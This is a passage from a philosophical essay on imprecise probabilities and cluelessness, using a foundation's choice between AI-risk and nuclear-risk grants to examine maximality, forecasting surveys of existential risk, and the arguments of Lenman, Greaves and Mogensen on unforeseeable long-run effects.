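Evidence also suggests that people's choices do not always reflect a ranking. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, describe an experiment about two programmes for a polluted beach, one that cleaned it completely for $750,000 a year and one that cleaned it partly for $250,000. When researchers asked 104 people to choose, 48 per cent chose the complete clean-up. When they asked another 170 people to state a figure that would make the programmes equally attractive, only 12 per cent of the answers favoured the complete clean-up. Cailloux and Destercke count such shifts as evidence of incomplete preferences, partly because they define a preference as something that survives irrelevant changes in presentation. The subjects might instead have had complete preferences that one of the questions distorted.

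*Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) reports an experiment designed to identify choices that no preference ordering in several broad classes of complete preferences could explain. Many of the choices that conflicted with expected utility theory also failed this test, and the paper attributes some of the subjects' deliberate randomising to an inability to rank the options. Cailloux and Destercke, drawing on work by Danan and Ziegelmeyer, treat a person's willingness to pay a small sum to postpone a decision as another sign of incomparability. This evidence shows that making people choose does not remove gaps in their preferences, though it does not show that having such gaps is rational.

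### One grant and many years

In a single choice, incomparability permits the foundation to make either grant, but it doesn't permit every choice. The ordinary nuclear grant is still worse than the improved one, so the foundation has as much reason as before to look for the best project in each field. In this example it also has to fund something, because each grant averts some risk under both functions and keeping the money averts none. Since comparing expected values doesn't settle which of the two grants to make, the foundation may decide on other grounds, and philosophers have proposed several.

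Over several years, the foundation has to consider its choices together. Suppose it makes one grant a year, the same three grants are available each time, and their effects add up. Preparedness averts 2 millionths under each function, and maximality permits it every year. Two years of preparedness would avert 4 millionths under each function, while one AI grant and one nuclear grant would avert 5.5 millionths under function 1 and 21 millionths under function 2. Choosing preparedness twice is the same kind of mistake as refusing both of Elga's bets, and the remedy is again to apply the rule to the whole plan, here the two years of grants. E-admissibility avoids this loss because it excludes preparedness in each year, but it still permits refusing both of Elga's bets when each is considered separately.

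The foundation should also keep a record of what it has turned down, so that a series of reasonable switches doesn't leave it with a worse version of an earlier grant. But new evidence has to override that record. If the foundation gives up the improved nuclear grant for the AI grant and then learns enough to discard function 2, it should switch to the ordinary nuclear grant, even though it turned down a better one. A foundation with precise credences would do the same after learning this.

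*Why Not Subagents?* argues that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments that complete them. A critic replies in the comments that the argument considers only a short-sighted agent, who rejects any trade that looks worse under even one of her value functions. A foundation that applied this rule to its probability functions would refuse to switch from the ordinary nuclear grant to the AI grant, which is worse under function 1, even if it knew that it could then switch to the improved nuclear grant. A foundation that plans both switches gets the improved grant without ever deciding whether AI work or nuclear work ranks higher.

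## Whether published estimates leave AI and nuclear risk incomparable

The AI grant and the nuclear grant were incomparable because the foundation held two invented probability functions that ranked them in opposite orders. To find out whether real evidence also makes such grants incomparable, a foundation needs a defensible set of probabilities for each risk and a way to tell when disagreement within those sets affects the ranking.

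### The ratio condition

Let *a* be the fraction of the existential risk from AI that the AI grant removes, and *n* the fraction of the existential risk from nuclear war that the nuclear grant removes. If all existential catastrophes are equally bad, the AI grant has the higher expected value under a probability function P when *a* × P(AI) > *n* × P(nuclear). Dividing both sides by *a* × P(nuclear) gives

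P(AI) / P(nuclear) > *n* / *a*

The left side is the risk ratio, and the right side is the required ratio. Under maximality, the foundation prefers the AI grant if the risk ratio is above the required ratio under every function in its representor, and the nuclear grant if it is below the required ratio under every function. If the risk ratio is above under some functions and below under others, the grants are incomparable.

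In the three-grant example, the AI grant removes one part in 10,000 and the nuclear grant one part in 1,000, so the required ratio is 10. The risk ratio is 1 under function 1 and 200 under function 2. The AI grant would rank first if the required ratio were below 1, and the nuclear grant would rank first if it were above 200.

A foundation can therefore rank the grants without knowing how large either risk is. Two advisers whose estimates of each risk differ a hundredfold will still agree on the ranking if they agree on the ratio between the two risks. Overlapping intervals for the two risks prevent a ranking under interval dominance, but not necessarily under maximality.

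### A set for nuclear war

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, a record of 81 years without an attack. Peter Walley devised a model that turns such a record into a set of probabilities. Under each probability function in the model, the agent reasons as if she had seen *s* extra years before the record began, with a nuclear attack in a share *t* of them. After 81 real years without an attack, her probability of one in the next year is *st*/(81 + *s*). She has no basis for choosing *t*, so her representor contains a function for every *t* between 0 and 1. The yearly probability then ranges from 0 to *s*/(81 + *s*), and this upper limit is about 1.2 per cent if *s* is 1 and 2.4 per cent if *s* is 2.

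The number *s* controls how fast she learns. Her interval runs from 0 to 1 before she has any record and is half as wide after *s* years. Analysts usually set *s* at 1 or 2, but the facts about nuclear weapons don't require either value. Another common method, the rule of three, divides 3 by the 81 quiet years to get an upper limit of 3.7 per cent a year. If the yearly probability were that high, the chance of 81 quiet years in a row would be only about 5 per cent.

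Under the model, each further year without an attack lowers the probability of one in the next year, from 1/82 to 1/83 and so on. The chance of no attack from 2027 to the end of 2100 is therefore 81/82 × 82/83 × … × 154/155, which equals 81/155. So the chance of at least one attack is at most 48 per cent if *s* is 1, and the same reasoning gives 73 per cent if *s* is 2. Compounding 1.2 per cent over the 74 years would hold the yearly probability fixed and give 60 per cent for *s* = 1.

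These intervals start at zero only because the count begins after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range predictions, and 80 experts in various fields. Some participants counted the two bombings as one or two events in 77 years, while others excluded them because they happened in a world war. If the foundation counts 1945 as one year with an attack out of 82, and *s* is 1, the yearly probability runs from 1.2 to 2.4 per cent and the probability by 2100 from 47 to 73 per cent. Counting that single year moves the start of the interval almost exactly to where the old one ended.

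Much more would have to happen after an attack for it to become an existential catastrophe, and the record doesn't help us estimate how likely that is. The tournament's medians give a rough idea. Superforecasters gave a 4 per cent chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030, and a 0.5 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by then. That suggests that about one such attack in eight would lead to deaths on that scale. The nuclear experts' medians, 4.5 and 1 per cent, suggest about two in nine, although only four of them answered the first question. For 2100, the two groups' medians imply that between 2 and 7 per cent of catastrophes on that scale would lead to extinction, which the Institute defined to include any fall in population below 5,000.

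Multiplying the lowest figures together, and then the highest, gives a range for the existential risk from nuclear war by 2100. With *s* equal to 1, the range is 0 to about 0.7 per cent if the foundation excludes 1945, and about 0.1 to 1.1 per cent if it includes it. Both ranges are too low if survivors of a nuclear war might never recover, because the tournament's question did not cover that kind of existential catastrophe.

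Most of the second range's width comes from disagreement about the last step, which more years of peace would not settle. Some forecasters thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global war would. Those who thought extinction unlikely pointed out that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere and that some people live on remote islands or in the Arctic.

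### A set for AI

For AI, the foundation can start from Carlsmith's six premises. Suppose it can say only that each premise has a probability between 40 and 80 per cent, given the ones before it. The probability of an existential catastrophe is then between 0.4⁶, or 0.4 per cent, and 0.8⁶, or 26 per cent. The upper bound is 64 times the lower, because each premise's range is twofold and the six multiply. Carlsmith's own figures for the first four premises, as Hadshar lists them in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, are 65, 80, 40 and 65 per cent, all within the range of 40 to 80 per cent.

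The product reaches its extremes only if a single function gives every premise its lowest value or every premise its highest. If any function that gave three premises 0.8 had to give the other three 0.4, the product would always be 3.3 per cent. There is some reason to expect such trade-offs, since someone who thinks AI systems will be very hard to control may also expect companies to notice and hold back from deploying them. But people who are pessimistic about one premise are often pessimistic about the rest, and a foundation that is unsure whether to share their outlook has to keep the whole range.

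A different kind of dependence arises within a single function when the truth of one premise makes the others more likely. For example, there might be two equally likely kinds of world, one where each premise has a probability of 0.9 and one where each has a probability of 0.3, with the premises independent within each kind. Each premise then has an overall probability of 0.6. Multiplying the six overall probabilities gives 4.7 per cent, but the chance that all six premises hold is the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.3⁶, or 27 per cent. If the first premise is true, the world is probably of the first kind, so the probability of the second rises to 0.75. If the first five are true, the probability of the sixth is about 0.9.

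Conditional premises like Carlsmith's avoid this error in principle, but a person estimating them has to imagine that the earlier premises have come true and adjust her view of how the world works, and it is easy to adjust too little.

The range also depends on how many premises someone divides the argument into. Three premises, each with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, give 6 to 51 per cent, and seven give 0.2 to 21 per cent. A foundation that merges two premises should therefore work out a new interval for the merged premise rather than reuse 0.4 to 0.8.

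If the foundation counts 1945 and allows any probability in its AI range to be paired with any in its nuclear range, the risk ratio runs from about 0.4 to 240. The required ratio of 10 is well inside that range, so the two grants are incomparable. If the foundation leaves 1945 out, the nuclear probability can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the risk ratio has no upper limit. The nuclear grant could then never rank first, however large a share of nuclear risk it removed. That is a strange conclusion to draw from a period that included the Cuban missile crisis, so there is good reason to count 1945 or to rule out the lowest probabilities on other grounds.

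### The newest estimates

The foundation built both ranges without asking anyone how the two risks compare. Ideally, it would have estimates of both risks from the same people, for the same outcome and period. Recent studies come close to providing them.

The closest published comparison is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters from May and June 2026. The Institute asked for the probability that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and for the probability of a catastrophe on that scale from any cause. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert puts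 that chance at 10 per cent, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 15 per cent.

The survey has no separate figure for nuclear war, but the researchers calculated AI's share of the total for each person. With rapid progress, the median share was 67 per cent, so at least half the experts think an AI-caused catastrophe is at least twice as likely as one from other causes alone, including nuclear war. With slow progress, the median share was about 30 per cent. This doesn't show whether AI or nuclear war is the greater risk, because the other 70 per cent also covers pandemics and everything else. An expert who doesn't know how fast AI will progress may have a stable view within each scenario but no stable risk ratio overall.

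AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its latest results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Portfolio, the group wrote in December 2024 to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading journals and conferences. About a tenth replied, and 1,580 answers remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake. The main question asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. This outcome is closer to existential catastrophe than the death of a tenth of humanity would be, but the question had no time limit. That may matter little, because according to the group's *FAQ*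 on its methods, it randomly assigns people to different versions of the question, including one limited to a hundred years, and all the versions had medians of 5 or 10 per cent in 2023.

Wording mattered far more when AI Impacts asked about timing, which bears on Carlsmith's first premise. The researchers surveyed gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when the question was about automating every occupation, the even-odds date was 2098. Portfolio reports that the people who ran the survey are not sure why the gap is so large. A foundation that used the second date would put a much lower probability on highly capable AI arriving by 2070 than one that used the first.

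For nuclear war, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* reports the forecasts of 110 experts and 41 superforecasters. The median expert gave a 5 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1 per cent. A threshold of a tenth of humanity is about 80 times higher.

These numbers cannot be combined directly because they rest on different definitions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, counted a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic. Its respondents gave each of 18 kinds of AI risk, out of 24, at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. Comparing those figures with a 1 per cent chance of nuclear catastrophe could therefore make the AI risks seem misleadingly high.

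### The tournament of 2022

The tournament is older but asked about both risks in the same terms. Catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The figures are medians for 2100:

| | Superforecasters | Experts on the risk in question |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Risk ratio for extinction | 5.1 | 5.5 |
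| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear war | 4% | 8% |
| Risk ratio for catastrophe | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Superforecasters and experts both rate AI as a much greater extinction risk than nuclear war, even though the ranges of their estimates overlap (0.38 to 3 per cent for AI and 0.074 to 0.55 per cent for nuclear war). The experts' figures are seven or eight times as high as the superforecasters' for both risks, so the ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk is almost the same in the two groups. For catastrophe, the superforecasters rate nuclear war as the greater risk and the experts rate AI as the greater risk, so a foundation that cared mainly about deaths in this century would have no agreed ranking.

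With the three-grant fractions, the required ratio is 10. Both risk ratios for extinction fall short of it, so the nuclear grant is better on either pair of figures, although AI is over five times as likely to cause extinction. The choice of horizon doesn't change this result, but it changes the ratios a good deal:

| Risk ratio for extinction | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.1 | 3 | 5.1 |
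| Experts | 1 | 9.2 | 5.5 |

These forecasts date from October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's review of the 38 questions with known answers, found that participants had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. The figures for 2030 are probably the most out of date. The 2026 survey cannot replace them because it covered catastrophe, not extinction.

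There is also a more basic problem with reading a column of medians as if it were one person's opinion. Suppose three forecasters give AI and nuclear war these probabilities:

| | AI | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 0.1% | 1% |
| Second forecaster | 3% | 4% |
| Third forecaster | 5% | 0.1% |
| Median | 3% | 1% |

The ratio between a group's median estimates can be one that almost none of its members hold. Here the median estimate for AI risk is three times the median for nuclear risk, but two of the three forecasters think nuclear war is more likely.

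The problem is worse for the tournament's experts, because the AI figures come from about 30 AI experts and the nuclear figures from 13 nuclear experts. The ratio of 5.5 therefore compares one group's view of AI with another group's view of nuclear war. Eighty-eight superforecasters answered both questions, but their medians for extinction from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters add up to about 0.5 per cent, whereas their median for extinction from any cause was 1 per cent. Either they had other causes in mind or their medians aren't consistent with a single probability function.

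A better representor would contain each forecaster's own pair of answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that people who gave higher probabilities for AI risk also tended to give higher ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so this representor would exclude many of the combinations that a foundation gets by taking each risk's interval separately. Allowing every combination of the figures in the extinction rows would give a ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk anywhere from 0.38/0.55, or 0.7, to 3/0.074, or about 41. The highest ratio combines the AI experts' estimate for AI with the superforecasters' estimate for nuclear war, and it may be that nobody holds both.

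How a researcher asks the question may also affect the estimates of both risks together. In a comment on the announcement, a reader points to the Institute's survey of the public, in which estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower when people answered in odds instead of percentages. Nobody yet knows how large this effect is for experts. If it shrank all their estimates in the same proportion, the risk ratios would stay the same even though every probability in the table was badly wrong.

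### How much of each risk a grant removes

The required ratio depends on the fractions. The table shows which grant ranks first on three sets of functions: the tournament's two pairs of medians, every combination of those medians, and the ranges built from Walley's model (counting 1945) and Carlsmith's premises.

| Required ratio | Two pairs (5.1 to 5.5) | All combinations (0.7 to 41) | Constructed ranges (0.4 to 240) |
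|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | AI | AI | AI |
| 2 | AI | Incomparable | Incomparable |
| 10 | Nuclear | Incomparable | Incomparable |
| 50 | Nuclear | Nuclear | Incomparable |
| 300 | Nuclear | Nuclear | Nuclear |

With the two pairs of medians, AI and nuclear risk are incomparable only when the required ratio is between 5.1 and 5.5, which would hardly ever be the case for a foundation. The constructed ranges make them incomparable at nearly every ratio a foundation is likely to meet. The evidence about each risk separately is much the same in the first two sets, but the sets differ in which views of AI they allow to be combined with which views of nuclear war.

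The fractions in the three-grant example are invented, and one real estimate suggests a much lower required ratio. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, experts estimated that the risk of a nuclear catastrophe would fall by 20 per cent if nuclear states reviewed their safeguards against accidental launch, and superforecasters estimated 10 per cent. If a grant raises the probability of such reviews by 0.1 percentage points, it removes one part in 5,000 of the risk by the experts' estimate and one part in 10,000 by the superforecasters'.

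For AI, Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion would avert at least 1 per cent of catastrophes, which implies one part in 10,000 for $10 million if returns are constant. With these figures the required ratio is 2 or 1, and the AI grant ranks first on both pairs of medians. Neither fraction is very reliable. The one part in 1,000 is a guess, and a policy that prevents 10 million deaths might do less to prevent extinction. But the calculation shows that whether the nuclear grant leads in the example depends on the assumption that it removes ten times as large a share of its risk as the AI grant does.

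The tournament's participants seem to have made a similar judgement. According to Hadshar, when the Institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. But when asked in the final survey how they would divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything, superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk. Hadshar tentatively suggests that they thought AI was underfunded at the margin, even though nuclear risk deserved more in total. The $10,000 question is the relevant one for a small donor.

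The fractions can also vary from one function to another. Suppose that on one function the existential risk from AI is 1 per cent and the AI grant removes one part in 5,000 of it. On another, the risk is 20 per cent but the grant removes only one part in 100,000, because systems that dangerous would be very hard to make safe. The grant lowers the probability of catastrophe by two in a million on both functions, so the twentyfold disagreement about AI risk has no effect on the ranking. If people who think the risk is high also think it is easy to reduce, they will disagree with others even more about the grant's effect than about the risk. A foundation should therefore ask its advisers for the product of the risk and the fraction, or at least ask the same person for both.

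### Who belongs in the set

Under maximality, one grant ranks above another only if it does better on every function in the representor, so one unusual estimate can undo a ranking. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at 10 per cent for AI and 0.1 per cent for nuclear war, a risk ratio of 100. His definition of existential catastrophe is broader than extinction, but if the foundation still adds his pair to the tournament's two pairs, the risk ratio runs from 5.1 to 100. At a required ratio of 10, the nuclear grant then no longer ranks first, and the grants are incomparable.

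Averaging doesn't protect against outliers here. If the foundation gives the two tournament pairs equal weight, the averages are 1.7 per cent for AI and 0.31 per cent for nuclear war, a risk ratio of 5.4. If it adds Ord's pair with the same weight, the averages become 4.5 and 0.24 per cent, and the ratio rises to 18.5. A foundation with a precise credence would then switch from the nuclear grant to the AI grant, whereas the foundation with imprecise credences would no longer rank the two. The precise foundation would switch as long as Ord's pair had a weight of at least 14 per cent. High estimates dominate an average of probabilities, whereas lowering an estimate from 0.38 to 0.0001 per cent would barely change it.

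Some estimates are much higher. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about half. Irving's estimate comes from interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, which found interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not a representative sample.

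The choice of respondents can change the estimates enormously. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, using an adapted version of AI Impacts' question. The median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 per cent. In the tournament, seven forecasters gave extinction from AI by 2100 a probability of exactly zero, and ten did so for nuclear war. The highest superforecaster estimate for AI was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. If the foundation included everyone's estimates, it could not rank the two risks under any plausible required ratio.

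Using only estimates from people whose forecasts have proved accurate doesn't yet help, because the Institute's researchers found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk in the review of the 38 questions with known answers. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Those people also overestimated how worried others were, which counts against them, but they could still be right about AI.

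The tournament also rewarded forecasters for predicting what others would say. Among the 16 superforecasters who did best at this, the median estimate for extinction from AI was 0.088 per cent, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. But superforecasters know each other's thinking, and skill at predicting a group's opinion is only indirect evidence of skill at predicting extinction.

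More discussion doesn't do much to reduce the disagreement either. Karger and colleagues found that four months of argument, with payments for persuasive reasons, barely changed either side's views. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together AI sceptics and people concerned about AI to look for near-term questions whose answers would reduce their disagreement. The Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* puts the gap between the two groups at roughly 20 percentage points, of which the best questions would have closed about one.

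So no external test determines which estimates to include. But a representor is supposed to represent the foundation's own state of mind, not list everyone who has published a number. Irving's estimate is evidence of unknown reliability. The foundation should include a probability of a half only if it can't rule out that probability after studying his reasons and how he came to be in the sample. It should apply the same test to the forecasts of zero. Few people who have thought about it for long could defend a probability of exactly zero for extinction from either cause.

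The foundation could also drop the most extreme tenth of functions at each end. It should then sort them by risk ratio rather than by the probability of either catastrophe, since two ordinary-looking probabilities, such as 3 and 0.074 per cent, can produce an extreme ratio. Trimming replaces maximality with a supermajority rule, under which agreement among 90 per cent of the functions is enough to settle the ranking. The result then depends on how many similar functions the foundation happens to include, whereas under maximality that number makes no difference. Trimming is a sensible protection against careless estimates, but it doesn't justify excluding a careful one that the foundation cannot dismiss.

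### When one risk changes the other

Some catastrophes count as both AI and nuclear risks. Forecasters in the tournament mentioned nuclear weapons as one way an AI system could kill most of humanity. In the 2026 survey, experts who gave AI a large share of the total risk argued that AI is becoming involved in every route to catastrophe, while those who gave it a small share regarded the other routes as substantial dangers by themselves. Part of their disagreement is about how to classify a nuclear war in which AI played a role.

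How nuclear wars started by AI systems are classified affects the ratio condition. Suppose the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent for AI includes 0.1 percentage points for such wars, and their 0.074 per cent for nuclear war excludes them. A nuclear grant that makes every kind of nuclear war less likely then acts on a risk of 0.174 per cent, and the risk ratio falls from 5.1 to 2.2. The foundation should count these wars under both headings, because either grant might prevent them. The exception is a war started by an AI system that is trying to destroy humanity and has other means of doing so. Removing the nuclear route would then make little difference, and only the AI grant would reduce the risk.

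A nuclear war that falls short of an existential catastrophe could also change AI risk. It might destroy the factories that make advanced chips and delay powerful AI by decades, or it might leave hostile governments racing to build AI systems with less caution than before. Let W be the probability of such a war, *d* the change it would cause in existential risk from AI, and N the probability of an existential nuclear catastrophe. A grant that removes a fraction *n* of the risk of any nuclear war then averts *n* × (N + W × *d*) of existential risk. If war would lower AI risk by delaying AI, *d* is negative and the grant averts less than *n* × N.

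The second term can easily be as large as the first, because nuclear war is so much more likely than an existential catastrophe resulting from it. If W is 30 per cent, N is 0.3 per cent and *n* is one part in 1,000, the first term alone implies that the nuclear grant lowers the probability of existential catastrophe by 3 in a million. If a war would lower the existential risk from AI by one percentage point, the grant has no net effect, and if a war would raise it by one point, the grant's benefit doubles to 6 in a million.

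Suppose that the existential risk from AI is exactly 2 per cent and the AI grant removes one part in 10,000 of it, or 2 in a million. The nuclear grant is better unless a war would lower AI risk by more than a third of a percentage point. A foundation that can't say whether war would make AI safer or more dangerous may therefore be unable to rank the grants, even if it has a precise credence in every catastrophe on the list. It would also have to decide whether delaying the danger past 2100 counts as reducing it, since a danger that arrives in 2130 is no smaller unless people use the extra decades to prepare.

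## The arguments that we are clueless about long-run effects

Nobody can say whether a nuclear war would make AI safer or more dangerous, but a foundation can at least identify that effect and consider it. Nobody will ever identify most of the effects of a grant, or of any other act. We are clueless about a choice between two acts when we have no justified verdict on which has the better total consequences. Several philosophers have argued that unforeseen effects leave us clueless about most of our choices, and the later versions of the argument are harder to answer than the original.

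### Lenman's objection to consequentialism

Johann Kühberger, a church musician in Passau, told his successor that as a child he had saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. Mogensen uses the story to illustrate how much an act's consequences can differ from anything the agent could foresee.

James Lenman argued in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that many acts, important and trivial, have vast consequences that nobody can trace. He was objecting to consequentialism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences. His argument starts from the fact that many acts change who will exist. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, describes someone who stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. For the rest of the day, both of them arrive everywhere slightly earlier or later than they otherwise would have, and they delay or hurry other people.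 If one of those people was going to conceive a child that day, a different sperm will almost certainly fertilise the egg, and a different child will exist. Everything this child and its descendants do is then a consequence of helping the old lady.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* sets out the rest of the argument. The consequences we can foresee are a tiny fraction of an act's actual consequences. If rightness depends on actual consequences, we can therefore hardly ever tell whether an act is right. That would apply even to Hitler's decision to begin the Holocaust, which also changed who came to exist. But we can tell that Hitler acted wrongly, so consequentialism is false.

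A consequentialist could count fewer things as consequences. In ordinary speech, another person's free choice often breaks a causal chain, so a shopkeeper who sells a knife does not cause the murder a customer commits with it. But according to MIT OpenCourseWare, this may stray too far from the spirit of consequentialism. Our reasons to give to famine relief don't seem to depend on whether a corrupt government or a drought caused the famine. Cluelessness is also a problem for non-consequentialists, since, as Greaves points out, any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight.

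G. E. Moore suggested, and J. J. C. Smart asserted, that the effects of an act die away like ripples on a pond. The example of the old lady makes this hard to believe, because the number of changed identities grows with each generation. Greaves also rejects the hope that good and bad surprises cancel out, using the mathematics of random walks. Suppose helping the old lady is worth 1 unit and has 10,000 other effects, each independently as likely to be worth +1 as −1. Many of them will offset each other, but their sum will still be about 80 units from zero on average, because the average distance grows with the square root of the number of effects. The chance that helping turns out to be the better act overall is only about 50.4 per cent.

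### Simple cluelessness

Greaves accepts that we can never be much more than 50 per cent confident that one act has better actual consequences than another. But she argues that consequences can still guide us, because we can choose by expected value. Each of the 10,000 effects is as likely to be good as bad, so together they add nothing to the expected value of helping, which remains 1 unit. To choose, the agent needs only the difference in expected value between the two acts. The unforeseeable effects don't change that difference, so she doesn't have to survey the whole future to work out the expected value of either act.

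This reasoning requires the agent to have exactly the same credence in each effect and in its opposite. Greaves defends this by symmetry, since for any story in which helping the old lady leads to an extra dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. Cases with this symmetry are called simple cluelessness, and Greaves thinks they are not a problem for anyone.

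Lenman objects that her reasoning depends on the principle of indifference, under which possibilities that the evidence favours equally should get equal credence. Without restrictions, the principle contradicts itself, because the credences it requires depend on how you describe the possibilities, as in the example of waiting times and yearly rates.

Greaves replies that the contradiction shows only that the principle needs restrictions. Statisticians who analyse medical trials usually start by treating the possible results even-handedly, and someone who rejected such reasoning entirely would have no grounds for believing a doctor about what a test result means. Greaves admits that nobody yet knows how to state the right restrictions, but thinks the principle clearly applies to the case of the old lady. That seems right, since the two stories about the dictator differ only in which act starts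 the chain.

If she is right, Lenman's argument loses most of its force against a consequentialism based on expected value. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a reply to Lenman that shares his paper's title, also argues that ordinary verdicts about expected value still hold when there are high stakes we cannot see. It adds that a theory of what matters could be true even if we could not track what matters.

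### Complex cluelessness and the bed nets

The symmetry fails in other cases. Greaves calls cluelessness complex when we have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one act would tend to be substantially better than those of another, and some reasons to think the opposite, but it is unclear how to weigh these reasons.

Her main example is the distribution of bed nets by the Against Malaria Foundation. Charity evaluators recommend it mostly because there is good evidence that the nets prevent young children from dying of malaria. But saving children's lives also affects the size of the population. A child who survives adds one person for perhaps 60 years and may have children later, but parents who expect their children to survive may decide to have fewer. Mogensen cites many studies in which falling birth rates offset the lives saved, and others in which births fall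 by less than one for each death averted. The studies use different methods with different weaknesses, so it is hard to draw a firm conclusion from them.

If the population does grow, it would put more pressure on wildlife and natural resources, and could make it harder for the poorest countries to develop. But larger populations have historically produced more inventions, perhaps just because they contain more inventors, and food shortages have sometimes driven improvements in farming. Many philosophers also think that an extra person with a good life makes the world better in itself. There may be political effects too. Emily Clough worries that when outsiders pay for health care, governments do less to provide it and citizens do less to demand it.

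The two stories about the dictator were the same story with the acts swapped, but none of these arguments has a counterpart of that kind. The case that the world has too many people rests on quite different facts from the case that it has too few. Greaves concludes that indifference does not help here, because no plausible principle requires a credence of one half whenever the arguments on a question are inconclusive.

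Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. The case of the old lady does look less simple once we consider that helping her may lengthen her life or encourage other people to help strangers. These effects have no exact counterparts if the passer-by walks on. A defender of the distinction could apply it to effects instead of acts. Effects that run through chance delays and conceptions would still cancel in expectation, while effects on trust or lifespan would need weighing. But then nearly every act, including the smallest act of kindness, has some complex effects.

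Greaves is much more tentative about what cluelessness is. She allows that a rational person might settle on a precise credence, which would make these cases like any other uncertain choice. She also explores the alternative that a clueless agent has a representor whose credence functions differ on which act has the highest expected value. Under maximality, the agent may then choose either act. She thinks this makes the donor too much like Buridan's ass, which starved because it couldn't choose between two equally attractive options. The donkey could have picked at random without a problem, but donors feel a deeper discomfort about their choice.

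Maximality does distinguish the donkey from the donor, however, because an extra handful of hay would settle the donkey's choice but a slightly cheaper bed net would not settle the donor's. Greaves prefers a rule under which it is indeterminate whether each act is permissible, because that would explain why donors remain uneasy whatever they choose.

### Mogensen's argument from maximality

Mogensen builds a direct challenge to charity rankings out of these ideas in *Maximal cluelessness*, which became a journal article in 2021. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation with Make-A-Wish. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation saves the life of a young child for about $4,500. An average wish costs about $7,500, and an especially elaborate one, in which San Francisco let a boy recovering from leukaemia play Batman's sidekick for a day, cost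 the city about $105,000. If only direct effects counted, there would be no contest. His argument that a donor may still lack a preference has three premises:

1. On any reasonable probability function, almost all of the difference in expected value between the two donations comes from their long-run effects.
2. The evidence about those effects warrants only imprecise credences, spread widely enough that at least one function in the representor favours Make-A-Wish.
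3. Maximality is plausible enough that we cannot rule it out.

The first two premises imply that a donor who obeys maximality and cares only about doing the most good need not prefer bed nets to wishes, or wishes to bed nets. In the third premise, Mogensen claims only that we should avoid conclusions that contradict maximality, not that maximality is correct.

An invented example shows the role of the second premise. Suppose a donation to bed nets saves one child directly, and its indirect effects either save *L* further lives in expectation or cost the same number. Let *w* be the donor's credence that the indirect effects are good, and treat a wish as worth nothing by comparison. The expected value of the donation is then 1 + *L*(2*w* − 1) lives, so bed nets are better when *w* is above 1/2 − 1/(2*L*).

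| Lives at stake indirectly (*L*) | Value of *w* at which bed nets are better |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Any |
| 10 | Above 0.45 |
| 10,000 | Above 0.49995 |

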